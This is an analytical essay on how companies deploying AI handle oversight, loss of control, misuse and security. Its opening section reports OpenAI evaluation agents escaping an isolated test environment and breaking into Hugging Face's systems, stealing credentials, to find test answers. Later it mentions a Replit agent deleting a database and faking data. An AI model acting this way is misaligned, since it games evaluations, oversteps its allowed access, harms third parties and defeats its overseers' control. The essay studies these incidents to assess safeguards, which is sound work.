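The second incident began inside OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company ran the tests in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents searching for answers to the test tasks got out of that environment and reached the internet. They inferred that the answers might be stored in Hugging Face's systems and broke into parts of them. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol.

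The incident was a loss of control for OpenAI and a security failure for Hugging Face. The security failure was unusual because Hugging Face was not using these models as a customer, so it could not have protected itself by choosing another supplier or negotiating a better contract. The incident wasn't misuse, because nobody appears to have intended harm. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

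The dates show how differently the two companies responded.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
| 5–7 July | Staff take a compromised internal service offline, then resume testing | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents compromise parts of its production systems |
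| 16 July | | Publishes its account of an attack it detected that week |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19–20 July | Investigates a new alert, stops the test and connects it to the attack | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials |
| 21 July | Discloses its models' role | |
| 25 July | Stops all training and use of the research model | |

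Hugging Face's response to an intrusion is a documented case of a company outside the frontier laboratories containing harm with its own checks. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. Staff then closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. They found no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

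OpenAI's report supports Hugging Face's account, which matters because companies have an obvious interest in reporting their own success. When OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. It had therefore taken protective action before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

Hugging Face contained the intrusion only after the agents had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of servers. Afterwards, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been slower.

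Suppliers' safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Staff first tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events using frontier models hosted by commercial suppliers. The suppliers' misuse filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack material. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

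Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. It doesn't argue that suppliers should remove their filters. The advice is sensible for a technology company with suitable servers and staff, but a small retailer would probably need to arrange the same help through a security firm.

It is less clear what Hugging Face had promised beforehand. Its disclosure mentions existing security policies and procedures, which outside specialists were helping it review, but doesn't describe them. The disclosure is better evidence of a working control than most AI policies, because it explains how the company detected a real attack and how staff responded. It doesn't specify who had the authority to shut systems down.

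On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and staff could have stopped the test. The on-call staff connected the alert to the test and judged that the test could continue. OpenAI took the compromised service offline in early July, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise the significance of the agents' communications with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Effective human oversight here required someone who could both recognise what the alert meant and stop the test.

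OpenAI's published commitments only partly covered this situation. The lower of the two thresholds in its G7 report applies before a model's release, but OpenAI did not intend to release the research model, which was a prototype. The company has since planned tighter isolation for tests, more monitoring of its models' reasoning and more centralised incident response.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. Running the model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for ChatGPT's customers but less so for companies in Hugging Face's position, because OpenAI had run the original evaluation without those protections.

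Hugging Face also shared details sooner than OpenAI. It had published a 23-page report by late July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI's much longer technical report came later. Delangue nevertheless praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

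### An internal AI tool in the Binance theft

Binance's first public explanation did not mention AI. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, dated 30 October 2026, said that an attacker may have used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit unauthorised withdrawals. Four days later, the company published a fuller account. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story, gives this sequence:

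- In June, an employee on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered tool. Binance later replaced the device and changed the credentials.
- In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious software after an interview for a job that did not exist.
- On 20 October, the attacker took over the machines of two wallet developers with the help of a computer compromised earlier and one of Binance's own AI tools.
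- On 29 October, the attacker moved the money.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

Binance stopped the theft by suspending withdrawals, and it also cancelled the authorisation that the attacker had used. But the attacker had emptied one cryptocurrency from five wallets in four minutes. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, an average of roughly $26 million a minute. An employee who reviewed transfers the next morning could not have prevented any of the theft.

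Stopping the attacker earlier would have been much cheaper. The theft came nine days after the use of the AI tool and more than four months after the first device was compromised. Binance dealt with that device, but the attacker found other ways in.

Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool. The attacker otherwise relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, and benefited from an employee permission that was too broad. Segal says "none of it required a model." He adds that security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI, but few have asked what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

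That question is also largely missing from company documents. In the examples that Saeri and colleagues quote from large companies outside AI development, criminals always use their own AI. At Binance, the attacker got past security and then misused the company's system. The case involves both misuse and AI security, so a company that treated them as separate problems could easily overlook it.

Segal shows that the tool was new, but not that it was decisive. The attacker might have reached the two developers' computers without it, and an ordinary administration program with the same access might have worked just as well. Either way, the company decides what an internal tool can reach and who can use it. A bank whose staff assistant can connect to colleagues' computers should restrict and log that access as carefully as it would for a human administrator.

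Segal also points to a weakness that has little to do with AI. Employees who suspect a job interview was fake can't report it without admitting they were looking for another job. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish them. Segal has no information on whether fear of punishment delayed a report at Binance, and his company sells a product for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but following his advice would cost a company almost nothing.

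Before the theft, Binance had publicly presented AI mainly as a defence. An article on its website said that more than 100 AI models supported its anti-fraud controls and reported a 96% reduction in exposure to illicit funds. Those models address crime by outsiders and would not necessarily detect an attacker using an engineer's computer and an approved internal tool. A company can have excellent fraud detection without controlling what its own tools are allowed to do.

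After the heist, Binance rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026), *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*. It also plans to spend more on AI-enabled detection and set up a fund for security research. Binance promised to cover customers' losses, and it later said it had frozen about $2.85 billion in assets, less than half the total. The promise protects customers only as long as the company can afford it, and few companies could absorb a loss of that size.

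### What a few cases can show

Replit's case shows that telling an agent to ask first does not guarantee that it will. Hugging Face's case shows that a company can contain an attack by an AI system without knowing which model is behind it. But single incidents don't show how often such safeguards work elsewhere.

The way incidents become public makes that even harder. Lemkin and Hugging Face chose to disclose, he his lost database and the company its intrusion. Binance could hardly have kept the theft quiet, since EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reports that a research firm traced $6.36 billion in transfers across ten public blockchains. A bank that stops its assistant after two mistaken refunds has little reason to tell anyone, so successful checks are probably much more common than the public record suggests, and small failures are probably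 more common too.

Binance does give one figure for prevention, saying that it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Even if that number is right, 57 stopped threats and one that succeeded don't establish a failure rate of one in 58, because the threats may have ranged from a clumsy email to a months-long operation and the count leaves out any that Binance did not detect. The one that succeeded cost $6.3 billion, so even an accurate average success rate would be a poor measure of how well the controls protected the company.

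Public incident databases contain far more cases than companies' annual reports, which almost never describe actual harm. But they include only what people report, mostly through the press. If the yearly total in the AI Incident Database rises, for example, AI systems may be failing more often, more companies may be using them, or journalists may be paying more attention. To calculate an incident rate, researchers would also need to know how many systems were in use and what they were allowed to do.

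Individual records can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with an AI-written summary, describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. A researcher who used that entry to measure severity would record a lasting loss and miss the safeguard that worked.

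## Which commitments persist, and why

The three large datasets of company documents measure different things. Saeri and colleagues counted companies that acknowledge a risk, the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO counted companies that disclose an arrangement for governing AI, and Jaworski and Sutton counted annual reports with at least one passage on a risk. Averaging their percentages would therefore be meaningless, but we can still compare how firmly companies commit themselves on each concern, from mentioning it, to making a promise, to having a working control.

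The table gives the strongest level that each set of documents shows for companies other than frontier developers. If a company describes a specific practice but gives no record of it, the entry is a promise.

| Documents | Human oversight | Loss of control | Misuse | AI security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of the largest companies | Not measured | Mention, very rare | Mention, often of attacks on the company | Mention, rare |
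| Survey of 2,972 companies | Promise, at 12.4% | Not measured | Not measured | Mention, rare |
| British annual reports | Not measured | Not measured | Mention, not separated from AI security | Mention, not separated from misuse |
| Telefónica's principles | Mention | Absent | Absent | Promise |
| SAP's policies | Promise | Promise | Promise | Mention |
| NTT's G7 report | Not measured | Absent | Promise | Promise |
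| TELUS Digital's G7 report | Not measured | Mention | Mention | Mention |

No entry reaches a working control. The nearest public example is Hugging Face's account of how it contained an intrusion, which is neither a policy nor an annual report. Seven of the 28 entries are "not measured", and five of those are in the three large datasets. Only one large dataset covers human oversight and only one covers loss of control, so any general pattern for either concern rests on limited evidence.

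### Oversight as a promise

Companies promise human oversight more often than they promise to address the other concerns. SAP makes this promise, as do 369 companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's survey. But those 369 are only one in eight of the companies surveyed, so the commitment does not generally survive.

It may be rarer still among American companies. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap*, from a firm that advises large investors on shareholder votes, reports that 245 of 3,048 American companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI in January 2026. That is 8%, compared with 40% for board or committee oversight in the Foundation's survey, which favoured large companies. Board oversight does not mean that an employee can switch off a customer assistant, but a company whose board has not taken up AI seems unlikely to have written a rule for doing so.

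There is a little evidence that some companies think about oversight more practically. In a passage that Saeri and colleagues quote, Salesforce warns that an AI system that exchanges emails with customers could send emails "that a sales manager may not have reviewed or approved". This specifies whose approval might be missing and for what, but it only describes a risk. A control would also need a rule about which emails wait for the manager and a record of how many waited.

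### Security, and a narrower idea of misuse

Cybersecurity is becoming the most commonly reported AI risk in British annual reports. In 2025 it was just behind strategic and competitive risk, but in the first 339 reports of 2026 it led by 53.4% to 50.1%, according to Jaworski and Sutton. Most of these disclosures probably concern criminals who use AI against the company, a threat that fits easily into security teams' existing work.

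Attacks on a company's own AI systems fit less easily, and few companies outside the model developers mention them. Mastercard, GE Vernova and NTT do describe threats specific to AI, such as poisoned data or hidden instructions, so the concern can reach companies that do not build frontier models.

Companies narrow other kinds of misuse in the same way as fraud. The global principles treat fake news and deepfakes as a danger to the public. The Brazilian mining company Vale also acknowledges the danger, but its worry is that they could "generate disinformation about Vale". This may well be a real problem for a company with a contested safety record, but the concern has shifted from the public to the company's reputation.

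SAP is the main counterexample, since it sets terms for what customers may do with its AI. NTT and TELUS Digital also address misuse of the systems they provide. All three sell technology to other businesses, which may be why they consider how customers could misuse it. A bank that puts an assistant on its website also gives the public an AI tool, but it probably thinks of itself as a buyer of AI.

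### Loss of control

Downstream companies rarely mention loss of control, at least by that name. In the sample of 200 companies, only those in the information sector, such as software and telecommunications firms, acknowledged misalignment, multi-agent risks or loss of human agency. The analysis of 50 American filings found no mention of dangerous capabilities or interacting AI systems.

SAP's 2022 rules on autonomy are the best evidence against the pattern. IBM's warning about deceptive agents and PNC's warning about automated systems also come close to being exceptions, although PNC's is written in ordinary business language.

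These examples show that a non-frontier company can write about control without using AI safety vocabulary. But they come from two technology companies and one bank, and the bank's warning describes no way to stop anything. The 35 reports filed under the revised Hiroshima questionnaire are a better test, because that form includes a question about whether companies with AI agents can interrupt them.

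### Discrimination and privacy do better, up to a point

Among the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledge discrimination by AI and 26 acknowledge loss of privacy, compared with 15 for AI security vulnerabilities. Some of their guidance is also unusually practical. L'Oréal's code of ethics describes a brand that has built a tool to recommend skin products and plans to offer it only to some consumers because it works less well on certain skin tones. L'Oréal's answer is that a tool that does not serve everyone should not go on the market. Employees could apply that rule in their daily work, and none of the passages on loss of control gives such usable guidance.

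Discrimination no longer ranks first when companies are compared on controls. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation's survey, 9% of companies report controls to reduce bias, while 12.4% report a human-oversight policy. Of those with bias controls, only 2% cite an outside audit. Of the 447 companies that say they use AI in human resources, where discrimination is an obvious danger, 7.4% (about 33) say they consult staff responsible for diversity on AI projects.

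Privacy commitments persist more often. Data protection assessments are about twice as common as bias controls, and 16% of companies let users ask for their data to be deleted and for AI systems to stop processing it. But privacy, too, can become a matter of protecting the company. Blackstone warns that someone might enter confidential information into an AI application and that competitors could then gain access to it, which covers commercial secrets as well as personal data.

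Some concerns outside safety do not survive. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power or that developers might race one another at the expense of safety. Effects on the workforce appeared in three British reports in 2020 and 132 (8.5%) in 2025, while environmental impact reached only 2.9%.

### Did the original signatories keep their commitments?

Some of the loss may occur before a commitment reaches a deployer. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and publish their models' capabilities and limits.

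In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from their text. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

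The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies about 40%.

Several indicators are close to the concerns in the global principles:

- **AI security.** The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from insiders.
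- **Loss of control.** The commitment on testing lists several risks, including a system's control of other systems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk on the list. Another company could have tested for this one and failed the indicator because it skipped a different one.
- **Misuse.** Every company except Apple published the uses for which its model was inappropriate.
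- **Authority to act.** Google and Inflection were the only companies to show that they empowered their trust and safety teams, for example by letting them use a full range of tools to block malicious actors.

The paper's results section gives 22.9% for model-weight security, but the abstract's 17% must be the right figure. The commitment has three indicators, and no company met all of them. If 11 companies scored zero, the other five could have met at most two indicators each, or ten of the 48 company-indicator pairs (20.8%).

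The signatories' own publications show the same pattern. Nearly all the signatories published a list of unsuitable uses, which takes a few paragraphs, but very few documented who had the power to act. A deployer that modelled its policy on these publications at the end of 2024 would have found many rules for users and little about internal authority.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the scores don't establish that the signatories broke half of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, and companies have a good reason to say little about how they guard model weights. The scores are also almost two years old, so they describe the start of the chain better than its present state.

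The scoring is also inconsistent when a commitment doesn't fit a company. Companies that build no audio or image models still received full marks for the commitment to watermark such content, which helped raise its average to 92.2%, but a company with few model weights to protect could score zero on securing them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model weight commitment seems inappropriate for companies that largely don't develop models, and they recommend tailoring future commitments to each layer of the supply chain. The 17% for model weights therefore reflects both poor disclosure by developers and the inclusion of signatories that could hardly meet the commitment.

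### What each explanation predicts

At least five explanations could account for what survives among deployers.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Governments never addressed the demand to deployers | Companies keep what the principles ask of all AI actors and drop what they leave unassigned |
| Companies report what threatens their finances | Companies describe attacks, lawsuits and fines, and leave out harm to other people |
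| Existing departments absorb AI | Privacy and IT security get controls; concerns without a department do not |
| Companies preserve what binding law names | A commitment is more common where a law requires it |
| Researchers did not look | Missing concerns turn up when someone searches for them |

The first four explanations all predict that commitments on loss of control will disappear. The OECD's clause on overriding systems doesn't specify who should carry it out, few companies have lost money from loss of control, no department has traditionally been responsible for it, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply. The near-absence of these commitments therefore can't show which explanation is right. Misuse and AI security are more useful for this because the explanations make different predictions about them.

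Asking companies to meet a commitment, and even getting their agreement, has not produced much public evidence of compliance. The OECD asks AI actors, including deployers, for safeguards against misuse, but banks and retailers mostly write about criminals' AI systems rather than misuse of their own. IBM, Palantir, Salesforce and Adobe signed the White House commitments by name, and their scores ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%. Still, few deployers have considered the OECD's override clause at all, which may be because the clause does not say who it applies to.

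Saeri and colleagues favour a financial explanation. They cite research which found that when companies can choose what to disclose, they report risks to their own financial position and neglect costs to markets, institutions and the public. This accounts well for Vale's disclosure about deepfakes, Blackstone's disclosure about secrets and all the warnings about phishing. It also fits the finding that companies mention human oversight more often in AI reports than in financial reports.

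Financial self-interest explains companies' treatment of AI security less well. A manipulated assistant could cost a bank a great deal, so a bank guided by its finances should mention the danger, but few do. Managers may not have recognised the risk yet. The evidence for the financial explanation is also somewhat circular, because annual reports exist to tell shareholders about threats to the business, and researchers who rely on them are bound to find financial motives.

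A company's existing departments predict which commitments it backs with controls better than they predict which ones it mentions. Companies with a data protection officer already know how to run a privacy assessment, and many have applied the same procedure to AI. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO similarly note that technology companies can extend their existing checks on software suppliers to AI suppliers. The drawback is that a department checks for the problems it already knows. TELUS Digital, for example, lists many conventional security tests but doesn't mention hidden instructions.

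Absorption isn't automatic, though. Many large companies have diversity staff, but hardly any of those using AI in human resources say they consult these staff. A department also needs a reason to get involved, such as a legal deadline or a manager who asks.

Regional differences offer some evidence that commitments persist when the law backs them. About 25% of companies in Europe and the United Kingdom let users delete their data and stop AI from processing it, compared with 16% of all companies surveyed. The Foundation attributes this largely to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people enforceable rights over their data.

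The GDPR also covers part of human oversight. Article 22 entitles people to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. That may be one reason European policies tie oversight to decisions about individuals, such as a rejected loan, and include less about an assistant that issues refunds.

The 25% is surprisingly low, because the law requires most companies that handle Europeans' personal data to honour deletion requests in at least some circumstances. The figure probably reflects the survey's strict coding, which required an explicit statement about AI, more than widespread lawbreaking. If so, the survey's other low percentages may also understate what companies do.

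A vague legal duty has less effect. British companies on the main stock market and on AIM, the market for smaller companies, must all describe their principal risks, yet Jaworski and Sutton found AI risk in 57.8% of main-market reports from 2025 and only 6.4% of AIM reports. Company size and the main market's stricter governance code could both contribute to the gap, but the shared duty was clearly not enough to produce similar reporting. Researchers can test this explanation after December 2027, when the EU's rules for many high-risk systems take effect. If it is right, European banks should then publish more about who oversees their loan-scoring tools, while their reporting on customer assistants should change little.

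Many studies were not designed to find the missing concerns. For instance, *Local Differences, Global Lessons* compares how news organisations and universities address risks such as bias, privacy, misinformation and accountability. The absence of shutdown procedures from the paper is not evidence that newspapers have none.

This can't account for everything, because Saeri and colleagues did look for concerns about loss of control. Their search terms included "misalignment", "self-replication" and "human control", as well as plain "AI", so almost any sentence about losing control of an AI system should have reached their classifier. But they were counting risks, so a bank that wrote "our duty manager can switch off the AI assistant at any time" would not have counted as acknowledging one. Researchers have therefore searched reasonably well for concerns about loss of control but hardly at all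 for safeguards such as off switches.

Financial interest best explains why companies come to interpret misuse as attacks on themselves, while existing departments with legal backing best explain which concerns get controls. Both explanations are needed, since a privacy department has money and staff partly because breaking privacy law is expensive.

### Imitation, and policies without practice

These explanations assume that each company responds to its own risks and duties. Two older sociological theories suggest that companies also respond to what other organisations do and expect.

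In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike, even when the similarity does not make them more efficient. Coercive pressure comes from law and from organisations a company depends on, such as a large customer or supplier. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers don't know what works, they copy an organisation that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, because lawyers, auditors and consultants carry the same training from one employer to the next.

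A company new to AI faces all three pressures. The EU AI Act is coercive, competitors' published principles are easy to imitate, and the same few consultancies advise many firms. Companies can copy wording directly, as SAP did when it adopted UNESCO's ten headings. Imitation could also help explain the spread of general remarks about AI that describe no specific use, risk, supplier or harm. Jaworski and Sutton found such remarks in 12.2% of British reports in 2020 and 56.1% in 2025, and suggest that some companies mention AI risk mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it.

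However, companies may use similar wording without imitating each other, since those that face the same phishing emails may describe them in the same way. Policies are also less uniform than the theory might suggest. *The fragmentation of responsible AI* found that only a minority of principles appear in most of the British policies it covers. This could be because the field is still young, or because companies imitate others in their own sector.

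In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because society regards them as proper, and that adopting them brings legitimacy and resources. The structures may interfere with daily work, so organisations keep the two apart, which sociologists call decoupling. Decoupling need not involve lying, since managers can sincerely approve an oversight policy, assume that competent staff will follow it and never arrange an inspection that might show otherwise.

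For AI, the theory predicts that many companies will have board committees, fewer will keep inventories of their models, and very few will have records of anyone stopping a system. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's survey found this pattern, but secrecy or inexperience would produce the same figures. At the luxury group whose business units struggled to apply its charter, inexperience seems a more likely explanation than a commitment made for show.

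*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) draws on Meyer and Rowan to describe how competition can weaken a company's genuine review process, by shortening the time for reviews and reducing reviewers to giving advice that product managers can ignore. This differs from ethics washing, which is meant to impress outsiders. The study covers Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and relies on governance documents, public statements and reports about disputes, which don't show most internal decisions. A fixed launch date for a bank's assistant could shorten a review in much the same way, even though the bank isn't racing to build the best model.

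Decoupling may not be permanent. *From Ritual to Reality*, András Tilcsik's 2010 study of a government agency in a post-communist country, describes how officials introduced a formal budgeting procedure largely for show. The agency hired staff to run it who believed in the method, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use the procedure in earnest. An AI ethics officer hired to improve a company's image could have a similar effect if the officer stays long enough and has some say over launches.

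Publishing a principle also lets outsiders ask how a company applies it. The investors working with the World Benchmarking Alliance first pressed digital companies to adopt AI principles and later asked how they applied them. Over roughly the same period, more of those companies set up formal governance structures. The investors may not have caused the increase, and a new committee, like a policy, can exist only for show. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental and social reporting in which companies sometimes disclosed information instead of changing their practices.

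An AI policy that names the person in charge may do more to change conduct than one that only promises training. The evidence for this comes from diversity programmes. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied these programmes at 708 private American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black employees in management. The broadest gains followed when employers made dedicated staff or a committee responsible for diversity. Hiring people into management isn't the same as supervising software, so this evidence is indirect.

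## How far deployers can act as a safety layer

A safety layer is a safeguard that can stop harm after the developer's safeguards have failed. Deployers can provide one when the harm has to pass through their systems. A bank can block a refund that its assistant wrongly approved, because the money leaves through the bank's payment system. The bank cannot stop someone who uses the same model through another company to write malicious software.

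### What a bank can see and change

Suppose the bank's customer assistant runs on a frontier model that the supplier hosts. The assistant reads a customer's message, looks up the account and, if it finds a wrong charge, sends a refund request to a small program that the bank's engineers wrote. The program automatically pays refunds of up to £50 and holds larger ones for a member of staff. It stops paying once the day's refunds reach £5,000, and it logs every request. The duty manager can revoke the assistant's access key, which blocks all further requests whatever the model produces.

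| Concern | What the bank can see and change | What it can't see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Which refunds wait for approval, who approves them and how long they have | How the model arrived at a request, beyond any reasoning the supplier reveals |
| Loss of control | The assistant's permissions, spending limits and access key; shutdown of its own use | The model's training; the same model running at other companies |
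| Misuse | Its own customers' conversations and refund patterns | What other companies' customers do with the model |
| AI security | Which records the assistant can read, who holds the keys, which outside text reaches the model | Protection of the weights, the training data and the supplier's servers |

The spending limits are the strongest part of this arrangement because they work whatever the cause. The bank pays out at most £5,000 a day, whether the model makes a mistake, a fraudster talks it into a payment, or an instruction hidden in a message hijacks it. The limits don't help with other kinds of harm. If the assistant shows one customer another's balance, for example, the bank can't take the information back.

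The bank can see misuse only in its own conversations. If a fraudster tries the same trick once at each of 40 banks, each bank sees one odd conversation, while a supplier that hosts the model for all 40 could notice the pattern. However, the supplier can't tell whether a customer really was overcharged. If the bank ran a downloaded model instead, it would have the weights, but few banks could find a dangerous tendency by examining them.

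### Written rules and built-in limits

Deployers can control an assistant more cheaply by writing rules into its instructions and relying on the model to follow them. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers, from Fudan University and the Chinese technology company Meituan, invented 30 companies with a total of 882 rules. They gave nine models these rules and 900 customer requests, each subject to at least two rules. Another model checked each answer against a list of what it had to include and avoid.

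The nine models got 33.1% of the answers wrong on average. The best, GPT-5.5, got 15.9% wrong, and the worst got 49.3% wrong. Five of the models were also tested on the same rules one at a time, and their error rates were only 2.4% to 4.2%. A bank that tested its rules separately would therefore greatly overestimate how well its assistant follows them.

Seven of the nine models had the most trouble with rules that require one step before another, such as confirming a customer's identity before discussing an account. GPT-5.5 failed 17.9% of these tests, and two models failed more than 56%. A bank should therefore make its account system withhold a balance until the customer has logged in, so that the check doesn't depend on the model.

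Liu and colleagues chose requests likely to expose failures, so a third is not the error rate in ordinary use. Some of the errors were also harmless, such as withholding information the customer was entitled to. But requests that involve several rules are common, making up 47.6% of 1,000 human-labelled cases from working chatbots. Chatbots got them wrong about three times as often as simpler ones. In a small test of three public municipal chatbots, 44 of 90 answers were wrong. Newer models may do better, but the bank would have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

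### Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Requiring a person to approve large refunds is also a built-in limit, but it works only if that person notices the bad ones. Experiments in other fields suggest that reviewers miss many errors, especially when a computer has already proposed an answer.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from about 82% to under 50%. These were specialists working in their own field, so a clerk approving refunds at the end of a shift could well do worse.

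Rare errors are particularly easy to miss. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005) found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Someone checking an assistant's refunds faces a similar difficulty, though the task is different. The better the assistant is, the fewer bad refunds the reviewer sees, and the less the reviewer expects the next one.

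*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, pools the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. Combining the two tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. A bank would therefore do best to give reviewers cases where they have information the model lacks, such as what a branch manager promised the customer last week.

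The legal scholar Ben Green is more pessimistic. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect of them. He adds that a promise of oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable. His criticism applies most to a reviewer who must approve everything. If the assistant made 3,000 requests a day and each took 30 seconds to check, the work would take 25 hours, more than three full-time jobs, and reviewers would be under considerable pressure to click "approve".

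The bank can at least measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security systems test screeners by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans, and the bank could similarly add a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue each week. The share that reviewers caught would be much better evidence of human oversight than a policy that requires it.

### How much gets through

The protection a control provides depends on how many deployers have it and how well it works. In a simple model, a control exists in a share *c* of deployments and stops a share *e* of the dangerous events there. Across all deployments, it stops a share *ce* of dangerous events, and the remaining 1 − *ce* get through.

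The table uses survey figures for *c* and assumes that the control stops 90% of dangerous events where it exists (*e* = 0.9).

| What the survey figure measures | *c* | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that publicly disclose a human-oversight policy | 12.4% | 89% |
| Large American companies that told EY they have a formal AI governance policy | 98% | 12% |
| Organisations that told EY they can halt an agent or revoke its access at once | 65% | 42% |
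| Organisations that told EY they can monitor, detect and recover across most or all agents | 6% | 95% |

None of these results estimates real risk. The 12.4% from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's survey counts only published policies, and the 98% is based on what executives told EY. Neither figure measures working controls, because a policy does not stop anything by itself. The two lower rows describe abilities, which are closer to working controls, but EY relied on the organisations' self-reports.

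How well a safeguard works matters as much as how many companies adopt it. If 98% of companies had a policy that stopped only 10% of dangerous events, about 90% would still get through. A control that stopped 90% of events would prevent as many if only about one in nine deployments used it.

The model also assumes that dangerous events are spread evenly across companies, but they are more likely where agents handle more money or more customers. If the 12.4% of companies with an oversight policy faced half of all dangerous events, 55% would get through rather than 89%. But the most reckless companies could also have the fewest controls and the most dangerous agents, in which case more than 89% would get through.

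Deployers' controls may also fail for the same reason as the developer's. If the developer's controls stop 99% of dangerous events and the deployer's stop 90%, only one in a thousand gets through, provided the two fail independently. But if a bank checks its assistant with a second copy of the same model, a hidden instruction that works on the assistant may also work on the checker.

### EY's surveys of executives

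The survey behind the 98%, which EY (2026) published in September, covered 202 senior AI decision-makers at American public companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 26% said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems, and 36% reported an AI incident with material negative effects. The 26% may well be too low, because a company that believes it can detect every agent has no easy way to discover the ones it has missed.

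Companies also didn't always follow the policies they had. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of the decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster. About half of the 91% that used AI agents had not adapted their governance to them.

The most encouraging result comes from assurance reviews, which check whether a system's controls work. Neely reports that 92% of the organisations that put deployments through formal review found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. This suggests that the reviews are worthwhile, though the figure doesn't show how serious the problems were, and companies may have sent their riskiest systems for review.

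EY has a commercial interest in these results. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises services for AI evidence, controls and human oversight, so the company benefits if executives worry about their controls and believe that reviews find problems. The admissions about bypassed governance are more credible than the 98% figure, since executives have little reason to invent a failing of their own company.

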